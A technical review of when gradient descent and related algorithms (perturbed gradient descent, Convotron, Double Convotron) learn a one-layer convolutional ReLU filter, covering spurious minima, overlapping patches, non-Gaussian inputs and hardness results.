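
### Why the output weights come right first

The best output weights have a positive alignment only if g exceeds the critical value g_c, which is at most 1. Heavy noise raises the average of g above 1 for every filter.

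The noise is as likely to be −ξ as ξ. If ξ is much longer than w, the shifted filter is therefore about as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one. Averaging g over the two gives

h(φ) = ½[g(φ) + g(π − φ)] = (π/2 − φ) cos φ + sin φ

The slope of h is −(π/2 − φ) sin φ, so h falls to its minimum of 1 at φ = π/2 and then rises.

| Angle φ | g(φ) | g(π − φ) | Average h(φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
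| 0° | 3.142 | 0 | 1.571 |
| 30° | 2.767 | 0.047 | 1.407 |
| 60° | 1.913 | 0.342 | 1.128 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average of g over all directions in p dimensions is about 1 + 1/(2p), and for p = 6 it is 1.087. Zhou and colleagues show in their Lemma 8 that if ρ_w is a large enough multiple of p², the average exceeds 1 by at least a constant times 1/p at every filter angle.

The gradient for the output weights a is linear in g and in a, so the noise ε cancels on average and a moves towards the best weights for the averaged g. Its alignment with the teacher's output weights a* becomes positive for every teacher, but it can be weak. If the entries of a* sum to zero and p = 6, the alignment settles at 0.087/(π − 1), about 4% of ‖a*‖². The output weights therefore cannot become accurate until the noise shrinks.

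Once the alignment is positive, the filter turns towards w*. Without noise, the pull towards w* is proportional to (π − φ) sin φ, which near the reversed direction shrinks as the square of the filter's angle from that direction. Under heavy noise, the shifted filter's angle φ averages about π/2, so the first factor stays near π/2 and the pull shrinks only in proportion to the filter's angle from the reversed direction. The filter therefore leaves the reversed direction exponentially fast. Exactly at the reversed direction, the average pull is zero, but the random part of the gradient immediately moves the filter away.

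Adding noise to the weights amounts to descending a smoothed version of the loss. *An Alternative View* (Kleinberg, Li and Yuan, 2018) describes ordinary stochastic gradient descent similarly and gives a one-dimensional example with many narrow minima. Weak noise left some bad minima in place, and very strong noise produced a random walk. Medium noise brought every run into a region around the right minimum, and restarting from there with weaker noise brought the runs closer to it. Noise annealing likewise starts with stronger noise and then reduces it.

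In the experiments on the convolutional network, though, the smoothing noise is much larger than the filter. The first radius is 36 and a typical ξ is about 31 long, while the filter has length 1, so the filter changes the direction of w + ξ by at most about 2°. The filter also moves a lot at each step. In a run with k = 100, ‖a*‖ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the formulas imply that a typical early step moves it sideways by about 1.6 times its own length. This early phase resembles averaging over random filters more than climbing out of a basin. The output weights adapt to an average filter, and their positive alignment then determines which way the real filter turns.

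### Runs that start at the spurious minimum

Zhou and colleagues tested their method in the 36 settings of Du and colleagues, with 1,000 runs for each. They started every run at the reversed filter with the best output weights for that filter. Each run had 20 stages of 400 steps. The step size started at 0.1, and the noise radius started at 36 for the filter and 1 for the output weights. After each stage, they multiplied the step size by 0.8 and both radii by 0.4, so the filter noise fell below the filter's length in the fifth stage. All the runs reached the global minimum.

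In 29 of the 36 settings, r is below the existence threshold, so the starting point was a spurious minimum; in the other seven, it was a saddle point. The initial radius of 36 equals p², but the theorem requires a multiple of kp², which ranges from 900 to 3,600 in these settings.

They also ran stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a few random examples. They used four examples per gradient and added no other noise. SGD started from the same points and also succeeded in every run. In a separate comparison with k = 100 and r = 0, both methods made little progress at first. With perturbed gradient descent, the alignment became positive in the third stage, and the filter then turned towards the teacher's. SGD followed a similar course with stronger oscillations.

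### Can small batches do the job alone?

The gradient for a single example is the student's error times the derivative of its output. With noiseless labels, the error at the global minimum is zero on every input, so every example's gradient is zero and SGD stops moving even with a constant step size. At the spurious minimum, errors remain and the gradients cancel only on average, so SGD with small batches keeps changing the weights.

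Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type*, analysed noise whose variance grows at most in proportion to the loss. Under strong conditions on the loss and the noise, SGD with a small constant step size converges to a global minimum with probability 1, even if there are spurious minima. From any point at moderate loss, SGD has some chance of jumping straight to a region of very low loss. Wojtowytsch notes that this chance may be exceedingly small, and does not expect such convergence on realistic time scales in complicated applications with a poor starting point.

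*Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026) explains that, in a linear model, sampling noise disappears at an exact fit, while noise from perturbed weights persists until the perturbation shrinks to zero. This is why perturbed gradient descent needs annealing. If the labels are noisy, SGD also needs shrinking steps, because errors then remain at the global minimum.

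A toy experiment in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) shows how sampling noise can favour the better of two minima. The worse minimum was deeper and broader in the training loss, but SGD still settled in the better one, where gradients varied less between samples. But the worse minimum came from chance variation in a finite sample, whereas the convolutional network's spurious minimum is present in the population loss.

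In a network with two patches and a filter with p = 6 entries, the sampling noise from batches of four would almost never free a run from that minimum in practice. With a* = (1, −1) and a step size of 0.1, the noise turns the filter by about 2° per step, as estimated from the variance of the individual gradients. The average gradient pulls it back, and the two effects balance when the filter is roughly 18° from the reversed direction. To escape, the run has to cross a barrier at 90° that is 0.074 high. In the usual estimate, the escape time grows exponentially with the ratio of the barrier height to half the product of the step size and the gradient variance. Even with the variance at the saddle, which is larger than at the minimum, this ratio is about 17, which implies tens of millions of steps.

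The plotted runs had 100 patches, for which a step size of 0.1 is large. Plain gradient descent on the output weights becomes unstable above 4π/(k + π − 1), which is 0.123 for k = 100. At 0.1, each step overshoots the correct average of the output weights and multiplies the error in it by about −0.63. Differences between small batches then have large effects, and an estimate that assumes small steps no longer applies. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes how overshooting can move a run from a sharp minimum to a flatter one, while SGD with small steps or very large batches behaves like plain gradient descent.

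The spurious minimum differs from the global one in its remaining error, which sustains the noise. Sharpness cannot be the distinguishing factor here, because the spurious minimum is flatter. In the directions of the filter, it has zero curvature, while the global minimum has curvature ‖a*‖²/2. Zhou and colleagues used a single batch size and a single initial step size for SGD, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of noise from the effect of overshooting.

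Their theorems also leave open whether small-batch noise alone avoids the spurious minimum. They extend the guarantee to gradients estimated from batches, but the batch size must be a sufficiently large polynomial in k, p and other quantities, and the method still adds the artificial noise. Batches that large make the sampling noise negligible, so the guarantee depends on the artificial noise. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs one-dimensional losses on which SGD converges to a local maximum, so small-batch noise does not always lead to a good solution. In those examples the sampling noise vanishes at the maximum, which is not the case at the spurious minimum of the convolutional network.

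### A shortcut that chooses the start

In a residual network, a shortcut connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the layer's output. Liu and colleagues put a simple shortcut inside the filter. They write the filter as

v = (1, …, 1)/√p + w

and rescale it to length 1 after each step. The first term is fixed and takes the average of a patch, up to scale. Only w is open to training. It starts at zero, so the filter starts in the shortcut's direction.

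The main assumption is that the teacher's filter lies within a distance of 1 of the shortcut vector, so the angle between them is at most 60°. They remark that the analysis works for any fixed angle below 90°. They justify the assumption with evidence that the trained weights beside the shortcuts of deep residual networks tend to be small. It is a strong assumption for an arbitrary teacher, because with p = 8 only about 8.5% of random filters lie within 60° of a given direction.

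The initial output weights can be anywhere in the ball of radius |S*|/√k, so the alignment may start negative and push the filter the wrong way. The output weights therefore start with a step size of order 1/k², and the filter with a smaller one of order 1/k⁴. During this stage, the filter stays within 75° of the teacher's even if every step turns it in the wrong direction. Meanwhile, g stays above 1, so the output weights develop a positive alignment of at least ‖a*‖²/5. After that, both layers can use a step size of order 1/k², and they converge to the teacher's weights.

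Liu and colleagues tested this method on the same teachers as the plain network, which had succeeded in 52 to 55% of runs. Every run succeeded with the schedule. With equal step sizes throughout, the success rate rose from 70% at k = 16 to 84% at k = 100.

The shortcut itself contributes less than this comparison suggests, because adding a fixed vector to w only shifts the coordinates. The gradient with respect to w equals the gradient with respect to the whole filter, so a plain network whose filter started at (1, …, 1)/√p would follow the same path. The spurious minimum still exists, and gradient descent sometimes converges to it in the runs without the schedule. The benefit comes from starting the filter at a good point and then changing it slowly.

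A slow filter does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the global optimum, because a random filter may start beyond the critical angle. But the critical angle is never below 90°, so gradient descent always succeeds if the filter starts at an acute angle and moves slowly enough.

The test teacher's filter is at 85.5° to the shortcut, outside the theorem's 60° assumption, so the experiment tests a harder case than the theorem covers. (The paper gives 81°, which would be right for p = 2.) Training starts so close to a right angle that a negative alignment can easily push the filter past 90° if both layers use the same step size.

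Some details of the experiment do not fit its description:

- For k = 25, the paper prints one set of initial output weights. Its length is 0.95, although the stated ball has a radius of 0.6. Longer output weights allow a more negative alignment, which makes failure more likely. A rough estimate from the update formulas gives a success rate of about 90% without the schedule for starts drawn uniformly from the stated ball, compared with the measured 74%.
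- For k = 100, the first stage consists of 1,000 steps of size 1/k² for the output weights. In that time, their deviations from the average move only about 3% of the way to their best values. This seems too little to raise the success rate from 84% to 100%.

The theorem doesn't depend on these figures, but the exact percentages deserve some caution.

### A skip that removes the minimum

Zimmermann and colleagues studied a skip connection that adds a learned linear function of the input, b·x, to the network's output. Their model is a fully connected ReLU network with Gaussian inputs and the population loss. The teacher has positive output weights and filters that lie in one plane, and the student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher. They proved that, under these conditions, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss.

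The skip connection removes spurious minima that no amount of extra width would remove. They constructed a teacher with two inputs and three hidden units, whose filters point at 0°, 150° and 240°. Without the skip, a spurious minimum exists for this teacher at every student width from three upwards. They conjecture that such minima can also exist when the teacher's filters do not lie in a plane.

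The theorem does not cover the convolutional network, but the same idea works there, as a short calculation from the earlier formulas shows. Add a learned linear function of the whole input to the student. For any filter and output weights, the best linear function cancels the entire linear part of the error, and only the error in the absolute-value halves of the ReLUs remains. For two filters at an angle φ, the average of the product of these halves on the same patch is h(φ)/2π, with the same h that heavy noise produces. The loss becomes

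ℓ = (1/4π) [ (π/2 − 1)(‖a‖² + ‖a*‖²) − 2(h(φ) − 1) a·a* + (S − S*)² ]

For a given filter angle, the average of the best output weights is (k + h − 1)/(k + π/2 − 1) times the teacher's average, and their deviations from that average are (h − 1)/(π/2 − 1) times the teacher's. Since h is never below 1, neither factor is negative, so the output alignment cannot be negative. Increasing h therefore lowers the loss, and h increases as the filter turns away from a right angle in either direction. Every local minimum has a filter angle of 0 or π. At both angles, h is π/2, the best output weights are a*, and the loss is zero.

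So the learned skip removes the spurious minimum for every teacher of this form, including a* = (1, −1), and creates no new one. The negated filter becomes a second global minimum, so training recovers the teacher's filter only up to sign.

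## What changes when the patches overlap?

When patches overlap, gradient descent can fail even if the output layer is fixed and the inputs are Gaussian. Brutzkus and Globerson proved that it succeeds without overlap, but they also found a two-entry filter that it fails to learn from at least a quarter of random starts. The problem is still tractable, because an algorithm that simply leaves the ReLU's derivative out of the update solves it from any start.

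Most convolutional layers used in practice have overlapping patches. The stride is the number of coordinates the filter moves between one patch and the next, and patches overlap when the stride is smaller than the filter's width.

### Why length and angle are no longer enough

Without overlap, two different patches are independent, so their contribution to the loss depends only on the lengths of the two filters. With a filter of size 2 and stride 1, the patches (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃) share x₂. On these three coordinates, the filter acts as (w₁, w₂, 0) for the first patch and (0, w₁, w₂) for the second. The angle between these vectors has cosine w₁w₂/‖w‖², and the average product of the two ReLU outputs is ‖w‖²/(2π) times g of that angle. The loss also depends on the angles between the student's filter on one patch and the teacher's filter on the next.

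With two patches and a teacher filter of (1, 0), the student filters (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both have length 1 and are at 45° to the teacher's. Both have a loss of 0.122 without overlap, but with overlap the first has a loss of 0.086 and the second 0.137. The proof for non-overlapping patches relied on the gradient containing only multiples of w and w*. Overlap introduces new angles, which add terms that point in other directions.

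### A quadrant that gradient descent cannot leave

In Brutzkus and Globerson's counterexample, the filter has size 2, the stride is 1, and the teacher's filter is w* = (−c, c) with c > 0. The teacher's filter gives a positive output on a patch when the second number exceeds the first. As before, the network averages the filter's outputs over k patches.

The teacher lies in the second quadrant of the plane of filters. A student that starts in the interior of the fourth quadrant, where w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, stays there forever if the step size is below 1/3.

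A filter in the fourth quadrant stays there because the pull towards w* is weaker than an opposing push. The pull comes from comparing student and teacher on the same patch, and has weight k(π − φ)/π. The filter angle φ is at least 135° in this quadrant, so the weight is at most k/4. The push comes from comparing the student on one patch with the teacher on a neighbouring patch, and moves each entry of the filter the opposite way. The angles in these comparisons are at most 90°, so the push has weight at least (k − 1)/2. With k = 4, the pull is at most 1 and the push at least 1.5. The rest of the step either rescales the filter by a positive factor or adds a vector that lies in the fourth quadrant, so neither entry changes sign.

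The push arises because a reversed filter's output partly matches the teacher's output on the neighboring patch. The filter (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂ on the patch (x₁, x₂), and the reversed filter (−1, 1) computes x₃ − x₂ on the patch (x₂, x₃). Both results tend to be large when the shared number x₂ is low.

A random direction falls in the fourth quadrant with probability 1/4, so gradient descent fails at least that often. The true rate is probably higher. With k = 4 and the filter's length chosen to minimize the loss in each direction, the loss peaks at a filter angle of about 98°, which suggests that roughly 45% of random starts fail.

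### How good the wrong answer is

Brutzkus and Globerson also computed the lowest loss in the fourth quadrant. With

h(k) = (k² − 3k + 2)/π + √3(k − 1)/π + 2(k − 1)/3

every filter there has a loss of at least

‖w*‖² (2h + 1) / (k²(2h + 2))

and the filter −(h/(h + 1)) w* attains this value. Since that filter lies inside the quadrant, it is a spurious minimum. Without overlap, the corresponding point is only a saddle.

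For k = 4, h is 1.910 + 1.654 + 2 = 5.564, so the lowest loss is 12.128/(16 × 13.128) ‖w*‖² ≈ 0.058 ‖w*‖². It occurs at −0.848 w*. The next table compares the loss at the reversed filter with the loss of a network that always outputs zero, taking ‖w*‖ = 1.

| Patches k | Lowest loss in the fourth quadrant | Share of the zero network's loss | Same share at the saddle without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
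| 4 | 0.058 | 28% | 76% |
| 16 | 0.0039 | 2.3% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.06% | 6% |

The loss is so low because the rises and falls in a sequence nearly balance. Since σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, the outputs of the filters w* and −w* differ by the average of c(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) over the patches. All the numbers except the first and last cancel, which leaves c(xₖ₊₁ − x₁)/k. The average of its square over inputs is ‖w*‖²/k², and shortening −w* a little lowers the loss to the value in the theorem.

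For long inputs, a run that fails in this way still predicts the labels almost perfectly, so the failure matters mainly to someone who wants to recover the filter. But the cancellation depends on the teacher. If w* = (c, c), the differences become sums and do not cancel, and with k = 4 the filter −w* has a higher loss than the zero network.

### The 1/17 experiment

Brutzkus and Globerson had no theorem for larger filters, so they ran gradient descent on more than 1,200 teachers. They used 50 or 100 patches, filters of size 2, 8 and 16, and strides from 1 to half the filter size. Most teachers had random entries, drawn from an interval that was positive, negative or centred on zero. Others followed a fixed pattern, such as all ones or values rising evenly from −1 to 1. They ran gradient descent from 20 random starts for each teacher and counted the runs that came very close to the global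 minimum, which they proved to be unique.

Every teacher had at least 3 successes in 20 runs. The researchers inferred from this that at least 1/17 of random starts always fall in the basin of the global minimum. At that rate, 76 restarts give a 99% chance of at least one success, since (16/17)⁷⁶ is just under 1%.

The fraction 1/17 is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the worst of more than 1,200 teachers, which had 3 successes in 20 runs. It is probably too low, because that teacher was likely unlucky. Even if every teacher had a true success rate of one half, the worst of 1,200 sets of 20 runs would most likely contain about 3 successes. But 20 runs per teacher cannot rule out a few smaller basins, and the experiment does not cover teachers chosen to be difficult.

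This is an observation, and no one seems to have proved it since. Recent convergence theorems for overlapping filters concern networks without a ReLU. *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (2026) studies such linear networks. *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that, with strides above 1 and enough generic data, gradient flow from almost every start converges to a critical point, which need not be the global minimum.

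One theorem about gradient descent itself allows both ReLUs and overlapping patches. Du, Lee and Tian (2017), in *When is a Convolutional Filter Easy To Learn?*, proved that gradient descent recovers the filter from a good enough start if the patches of each input are sufficiently similar to one another. A random start is good enough with probability above 1/4. But the similarity condition also depends on the unknown filter and the input distribution, and it is unclear which patch layouts satisfy it. Independent Gaussian inputs are far from the favourable case of similar patches, because even neighbouring patches can look very different.

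### Convotron: leaving out the derivative

Goel, Klivans and Meka (2018), in *Learning One Convolutional Layer with Overlapping Patches*, changed the algorithm instead. Their method, Convotron, draws one example (x, y) at a time, where y is the label, and updates the filter by

w ← w + η (y − f(x)) Σᵢ Zᵢ

Stochastic gradient descent would use

w ← w + η (y − f(x)) Σᵢ σ′(w·Zᵢ) Zᵢ

up to a constant factor. The derivative σ′ is 1 where the student's ReLU is on and 0 where it is off, so gradient descent learns only from patches to which the current filter responds. Convotron learns from all of them. It can even start at w = 0, where the ordinary gradient is undefined.

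Leaving out the derivative helps because of a symmetry. Suppose an input x is exactly as likely as −x. The product of the ReLU's absolute-value half with any linear function of x then changes sign when x does, so it averages to zero. Only the straight-line half remains:

E[σ(u·x)(v·x)] = ½ E[(u·x)(v·x)]

Applying this to every pair of patches gives Convotron's average step. For independent inputs of variance 1, it is

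(η/2k) P (w* − w)

where P is a p × p matrix. Its entry in row i and column j counts the pairs of patches in which the i-th number of one is the j-th number of the other. This is the average step of an ordinary linear regression. If all the eigenvalues of P are positive, the average step is zero only at w = w*, so there is no spurious point at which to get stuck.

In the counterexample, P has k on the diagonal and k − 1 off it. Its eigenvalues are 2k − 1 in the direction (1, 1) and 1 in the direction (1, −1). With k = 4, each Convotron step removes on average a fraction 7η/8 of the error in the first direction and η/8 in the second. Gradient descent stops at −0.848 w*, but Convotron's average step there is 0.23η w*, and it continues through the origin to the teacher.

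The small eigenvalue and the low loss of the reversed filter have the same cause. The loss at −w* is w*ᵀPw*/k², so a filter is hard to distinguish from its reverse when it lies in a direction where P is small. If the input were a ring, with a final patch (xₖ, x₁), rises and falls would balance exactly, so one eigenvalue of P would be zero. For w* in that direction, w* and −w* would compute the same function, and no algorithm could tell them apart.

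### What Convotron needs

Goel and colleagues' guarantee covers networks with average pooling and either ReLUs or leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a constant between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero. The inputs must be symmetric about the origin but need not be Gaussian or even continuous. The labels may contain noise whose mean is zero for every input. The smallest eigenvalue of P, adjusted for correlations between the inputs, must not be too close to zero.

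Anyone who knows the patch layout can check this last condition. For patches at regular intervals along a line, Goel and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue of P is at least 1/2, provided the input is at least about twice as long as the filter. For rectangular patches on a two-dimensional grid, the bound is 1/4. The number of steps is then polynomial in the size of the problem. It grows with log(1/ε) when there is no noise and with 1/ε when there is, where ε is the squared error of the filter relative to ‖w*‖². Each step uses a fresh example, so the same bound applies to the number of examples.

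They found an even simpler method for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance when at least one patch shares no coordinates with the others. The update can use that patch alone instead of the sum, however much the other patches overlap. The average step is proportional to w* − w.

The Convotron paper compares its algorithm with stochastic gradient descent from 50 random starts at each step size. One test used 8 inputs, stride 1 and a filter chosen to be difficult, proportional to (1, −1, 1, −1). Gradient descent did well in a narrow range of step sizes, but up to nearly half of its runs failed outside that range. Convotron succeeded every time once the step size was small enough. In a second test, gradient descent did worse with strongly correlated inputs on a filter it had learned reliably from uncorrelated ones. A run counted as a failure if its filter was still more than 0.1 from the teacher's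 after a fixed number of steps, so some failed runs may have been slow rather than trapped.

Convotron's success shows that the filter can be learned efficiently, but it doesn't show that gradient descent learns it. In the two-entry example, the first claim is true and the second is false. Convotron's guarantee also assumes that a network of the right form produced the labels. Gradient descent is designed to reduce the squared error whatever the source of the labels, whereas Convotron stops where the errors are uncorrelated with the summed patches. If no filter fits the labels, that point may not have the lowest squared error.

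A later paper, *Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data-Poisoning Attack* (2020), also drops the derivative. It uses a similar update with small batches and an arbitrary starting point, and allows an adversary to corrupt some of the labels.

### Learning the output weights as well

Du and Goel (2018), in *Improved Learning of One-hidden-layer Convolutional Neural Networks with Overlaps*, extended the method to learned output weights. They assume symmetric, bounded, uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. They also require patches to overlap by less than half, so the stride must be at least ⌊p/2⌋ + 1 for a filter of size p. Each patch then has a middle segment that belongs to no other patch, such as the middle number when p = 3 and the stride is 2.

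The algorithm has three stages:

1. Double Convotron learns the output weights together with the part of the filter that acts on the middle segments. It drops the ReLU's derivative in the filter's update and uses w·Z in place of σ(w·Z) in the update for the output weights.
2. Convotron learns the whole filter twice, once with the output weights a from the first stage and once with −a.
3. The algorithm measures the error of both candidates on fresh validation examples and keeps the better one.

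In the first stage, the symmetry again removes the absolute-value halves of the ReLUs. The remaining problem is to find two vectors whose table of products, wᵢaⱼ, matches the teacher's. With an added term that keeps the two vectors equally long, this problem has no spurious minima, and all its saddles are strict. Random noise in the updates moves the algorithm away from the saddles.

The products do not change if both vectors change sign, so the first stage cannot distinguish (w*, a*) from (−w*, −a*). The same ambiguity causes the spurious minimum of the learned-output network without overlap. Du and Goel's algorithm computes both candidates and uses validation examples to choose between them. The actual network includes the ReLUs, so it fits these examples only with the right sign.

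The guarantee requires that the teacher's filter not be too small on the middle segment, a condition the theorem does not mention. If the filter is zero there, as (1, 0, 1) is with stride 2, all the products used in the first stage are zero and carry no information about the output weights.

In 2019, Cao and Gu compared methods for learning networks of this type. Of the methods they listed, only Convotron and Double Convotron handled both ReLUs and overlapping patches, and only Double Convotron also learned the output weights. Double Convotron's limit on overlap excludes many common layers, such as those with filters of size 3 and stride 1. It also narrowly excludes the counterexample's layout, where neighbouring patches share exactly half their coordinates and only the two end patches have a coordinate that is in no other patch.

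## What changes when the inputs are not Gaussian or the data are limited?

If the inputs can have any distribution, gradient descent can fail badly, and probably no efficient algorithm always finds the best filter. Brutzkus and Globerson proved this for the fixed-output network without overlap, the same network that gradient descent learns from Gaussian inputs. Some non-Gaussian inputs are also easy to learn from, but the known conditions are strict. For limited data, Cao and Gu proved a guarantee for an algorithm similar to gradient descent, but the algorithm still needs a starting point with the right signs.

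### Why arbitrary inputs make the problem hard

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

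Brutzkus and Globerson show that a learner could solve the set splitting problem, which is NP-complete for every k ≥ 2, if it could return a filter with mean squared error below 1/(4k⁵d) whenever some filter fits the labelled inputs perfectly. The problem gives d elements and a list of at most (k − 1)d subsets of them. The task is to sort the elements into k groups so that no listed subset lies entirely within one group.

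To turn a puzzle into training data, let v be a vector of d zeros and ones that marks some of the puzzle's elements. Each patch has k blocks of d numbers, and patch l contains v in its l-th block and zeros everywhere else. The filter also has k blocks, and only its l-th block affects the result on patch l. The network therefore behaves as if each patch had its own filter, even though all the patches share one.

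Each element gives a training point with label 1/k, and each listed subset gives one with label 0. For k = 2, the elements 1, 2 and 3, and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the groups {1, 3} and {2} solve the puzzle. The matching filter has one block per group, with a 1 for each element in the group and −d for each of the others. Here d = 3, so w = (1, −3, 1, −3, 1, −3).

| Training point | v | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Output | Label |
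|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −3 | ½ | ½ |
| Element 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −3 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Element 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | −3 | ½ | ½ |
| Subset {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Subset {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The same construction gives zero loss for any solved puzzle, because a subset not contained in a group includes at least one −d, which outweighs all its ones.

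A filter with a small enough loss also gives a solution. There are at most kd training points, so if the mean squared error is below 1/(4k⁵d), the error on each point is below 1/(2k²). The output for a single element is then above 1/(2k), so at least one block has an entry above 1/(2k) for that element. The element goes in that block's group. If a listed subset lay entirely within one group, the network's output on it would be at least 1/(2k²), which the error bound rules out.

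If we add {1, 3} to the list in the example, the puzzle has no solution, because two of the three elements must share a group. Every filter then has a mean squared error of at least 1/384.

### Gradient descent on the constructed inputs

Brutzkus and Globerson built a solvable puzzle with 40 elements, two groups and 760 subsets of 20 elements each, which gives 800 training points. For comparison, they drew 800 Gaussian inputs and labelled them with the same teacher, the filter that solves the puzzle. They trained on both sets with AdaGrad, a variant of gradient descent that gives each weight its own step size.

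On the Gaussian inputs, AdaGrad recovered the teacher's filter. On the constructed inputs, the loss levelled off near 0.06, while a filter of zeros has a loss of about 0.1. These figures are probably root-mean-square errors, because the zero filter is wrong by ½ on 40 of the 800 points, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0125 and a root-mean-square error of 0.11.

Gradient descent fails on this construction because a filter entry that starts negative stays negative. The training point for that entry's element cannot raise it, because the ReLU is off there and the gradient is zero. The subset points have label 0, so they can only push the entry down. AdaGrad does not help, because it changes the size of each entry's step but not its sign.

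With two patches, each element has two entries in the filter. If both start negative, which happens with probability 1/4, the network returns 0 for that element however long training lasts. On average this happens to 10 of the 40 elements. If AdaGrad fits everything else perfectly, the mean squared error is 10 × 0.25/800 ≈ 0.0031, which gives a root mean squared error of about 0.056, close to the observed value. Restarts don't fix this, because the chance that a random start avoids the problem for all 40 elements is (3/4)⁴⁰, about one in 100,000.

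### Conditions that can replace Gaussian inputs

Du, Lee and Tian looked for properties of the inputs that rule out such traps. They point out that hardness proofs of this kind restrict the inputs to discrete points, whereas their own theorems concern continuous distributions.

They begin with a single neuron (k = 1). Let A be the average of ZZᵀ over the inputs to which both the student and the teacher respond, counting all other inputs as zero. Let B be the same average over the inputs to which only the student responds. The gradient is then

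∇ℓ = A(w − w*) + Bw

Its inner product with w − w* is

(w − w*)ᵀA(w − w*) + wᵀBw − w*ᵀBw

The first two terms cannot be negative. Neither can the third, because w·Z and w*·Z have opposite signs wherever only the student responds. A small enough step therefore never moves the filter away from w*, and this holds for any input distribution because the argument uses only the definition of the ReLU.

The filter could still stop short of w*, so the speed depends on how evenly the inputs spread over directions. Du, Lee and Tian measure this with three quantities:

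- γ(φ) is the smallest eigenvalue of A over all filters at angle φ to the teacher's.
- L(φ) is the largest eigenvalue of A over the same filters.
- β is a constant such that the largest eigenvalue of B is at most βφ, for angles up to 90°.

A small γ means that some direction hardly occurs among the inputs that both filters respond to, so errors in that direction shrink slowly. For Gaussian inputs, a direct calculation gives γ = (π − φ − sin φ)/2π and L = (π − φ + sin φ)/2π, and β = 1/π is enough. (The paper says that γ and L are equal for all rotation-invariant inputs, but this is true only at φ = 0.)

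Their Theorem 2.2 requires a start with ‖w₀ − w*‖ < ‖w*‖, which is the ball around w* that Tian used. Let φₜ be the angle whose sine is ‖wₜ − w*‖/‖w*‖. This is an upper limit on the filter angle. If the step size η is at most the minimum of γ(φ)/(2(L(φ) + 4β)²) over angles up to φₜ, then

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − ηγ(φₜ)/2) ‖wₜ − w*‖²

The error therefore shrinks geometrically. With Gaussian inputs and φₜ near 90°, γ is 0.091 and the largest permitted step size is 0.016, so the theorem guarantees a reduction of 0.07% per step. Near w*, γ is 0.5, the largest permitted step size is 0.080 and the guaranteed reduction is 2% per step. Du, Lee and Tian see this as justifying the common practice of starting with a small step size and increasing it later.

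### When the patches must resemble each other

When an input has several patches, the student and teacher may both respond to one patch while only the student responds to another. Products of such patches appear in the gradient and can push the filter away from w*. Du, Lee and Tian therefore add a constant L_cross that limits these mixed terms to L_cross φ in total. If all patches of an input are identical, they fall in the same region and L_cross is zero.

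In the definitions of γ, L and β, they replace Z by the sum of the patches in the relevant region, divided by k. Theorem 3.1 then gives the same geometric convergence with γ − 6L_cross in place of γ, as long as γ(φ₀) > 6L_cross and the step size is small enough. The number of steps is proportional to

((L(0) + 10L_cross + 4β)/(γ(φ₀) − 6L_cross))² log(1/ε)

although the paper prints the fraction upside down.

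Let φ* be the largest angle at which γ exceeds 6L_cross. If cos φ* is below 1/√(8πp), a random starting filter drawn uniformly from the ball of radius ‖w*‖ cos φ* around the origin is good enough with probability above 1/4. For p = 9, this requires φ* to be above 86°, so γ must exceed 6L_cross almost up to a right angle.

Independent Gaussian patches never satisfy γ > 6L_cross when k is at least 2, because γ is at most 1/(2k) and L_cross is at least (k − 1)/(2πk). With two patches, γ is at most 0.25 and 6L_cross is at least about 0.48, and the gap between these bounds widens as k grows. So the theorem does not generalise Brutzkus and Globerson's Gaussian result for the fixed-output network, which covers independent patches. It applies where the patches help because they are similar.

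Du, Lee and Tian give an example of inputs that qualify. Every patch has length 1 and lies within an angle ρ of the input's average patch, and few patches lie near the boundary at which the teacher's ReLU switches on. If a patch lies within an angle φ of that boundary with probability at most μφ, then L_cross is at most 3μ, and γ is at least its value for the average patch minus 4(1 − cos ρ). They argue that image patches often form clusters, so few patches lie near a boundary between clusters.

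However, few collections of real images are likely to meet the conditions for this guarantee. With patches of length 1, the eigenvalues of the averaged matrix add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/p. For a 3 × 3 filter (p = 9), the guarantee applies only if ρ is below 13.5°, even if no patch lies near the boundary, and μ is below 0.0062, even if all the patches are identical.

The experiments test the trends but not the limits. On artificial data, gradient descent converged faster when the inputs were spread more evenly across directions and when the patches within an input were more alike. Further experiments used MNIST images of handwritten digits, labelled with either a random filter or a Gabor filter, a striped pattern that detects edges. SGD brought the loss close to zero, but often learned a different filter from the one used to label the images.

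Filters on the straight line between the learned filter and the teacher's also had low loss. The researchers suspect that the images occupy only a few of the possible directions, so filters that differ only in the other directions give the same outputs. In that case γ is close to zero and the theorem no longer applies, but predictions on similar images are no worse.

### From the population loss to a sample

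In practice, training minimises the average loss over n examples. A result about the population loss carries over only if the sample gradient is close to the population gradient at all relevant weights at once. For one fixed set of weights, the law of large numbers ensures this when n is large. But the weights that gradient descent reaches depend on the sample, so they might be ones where the two gradients differ substantially.

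Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, proved that for a broad class of smooth losses with m weights and n samples, the gradients and Hessians of the sample and population losses differ uniformly by at most the order of √(m log n/n). If every Hessian eigenvalue of the population loss is also well away from zero wherever its gradient is small, each critical point of the population loss has exactly one nearby counterpart of the same type in the sample loss.

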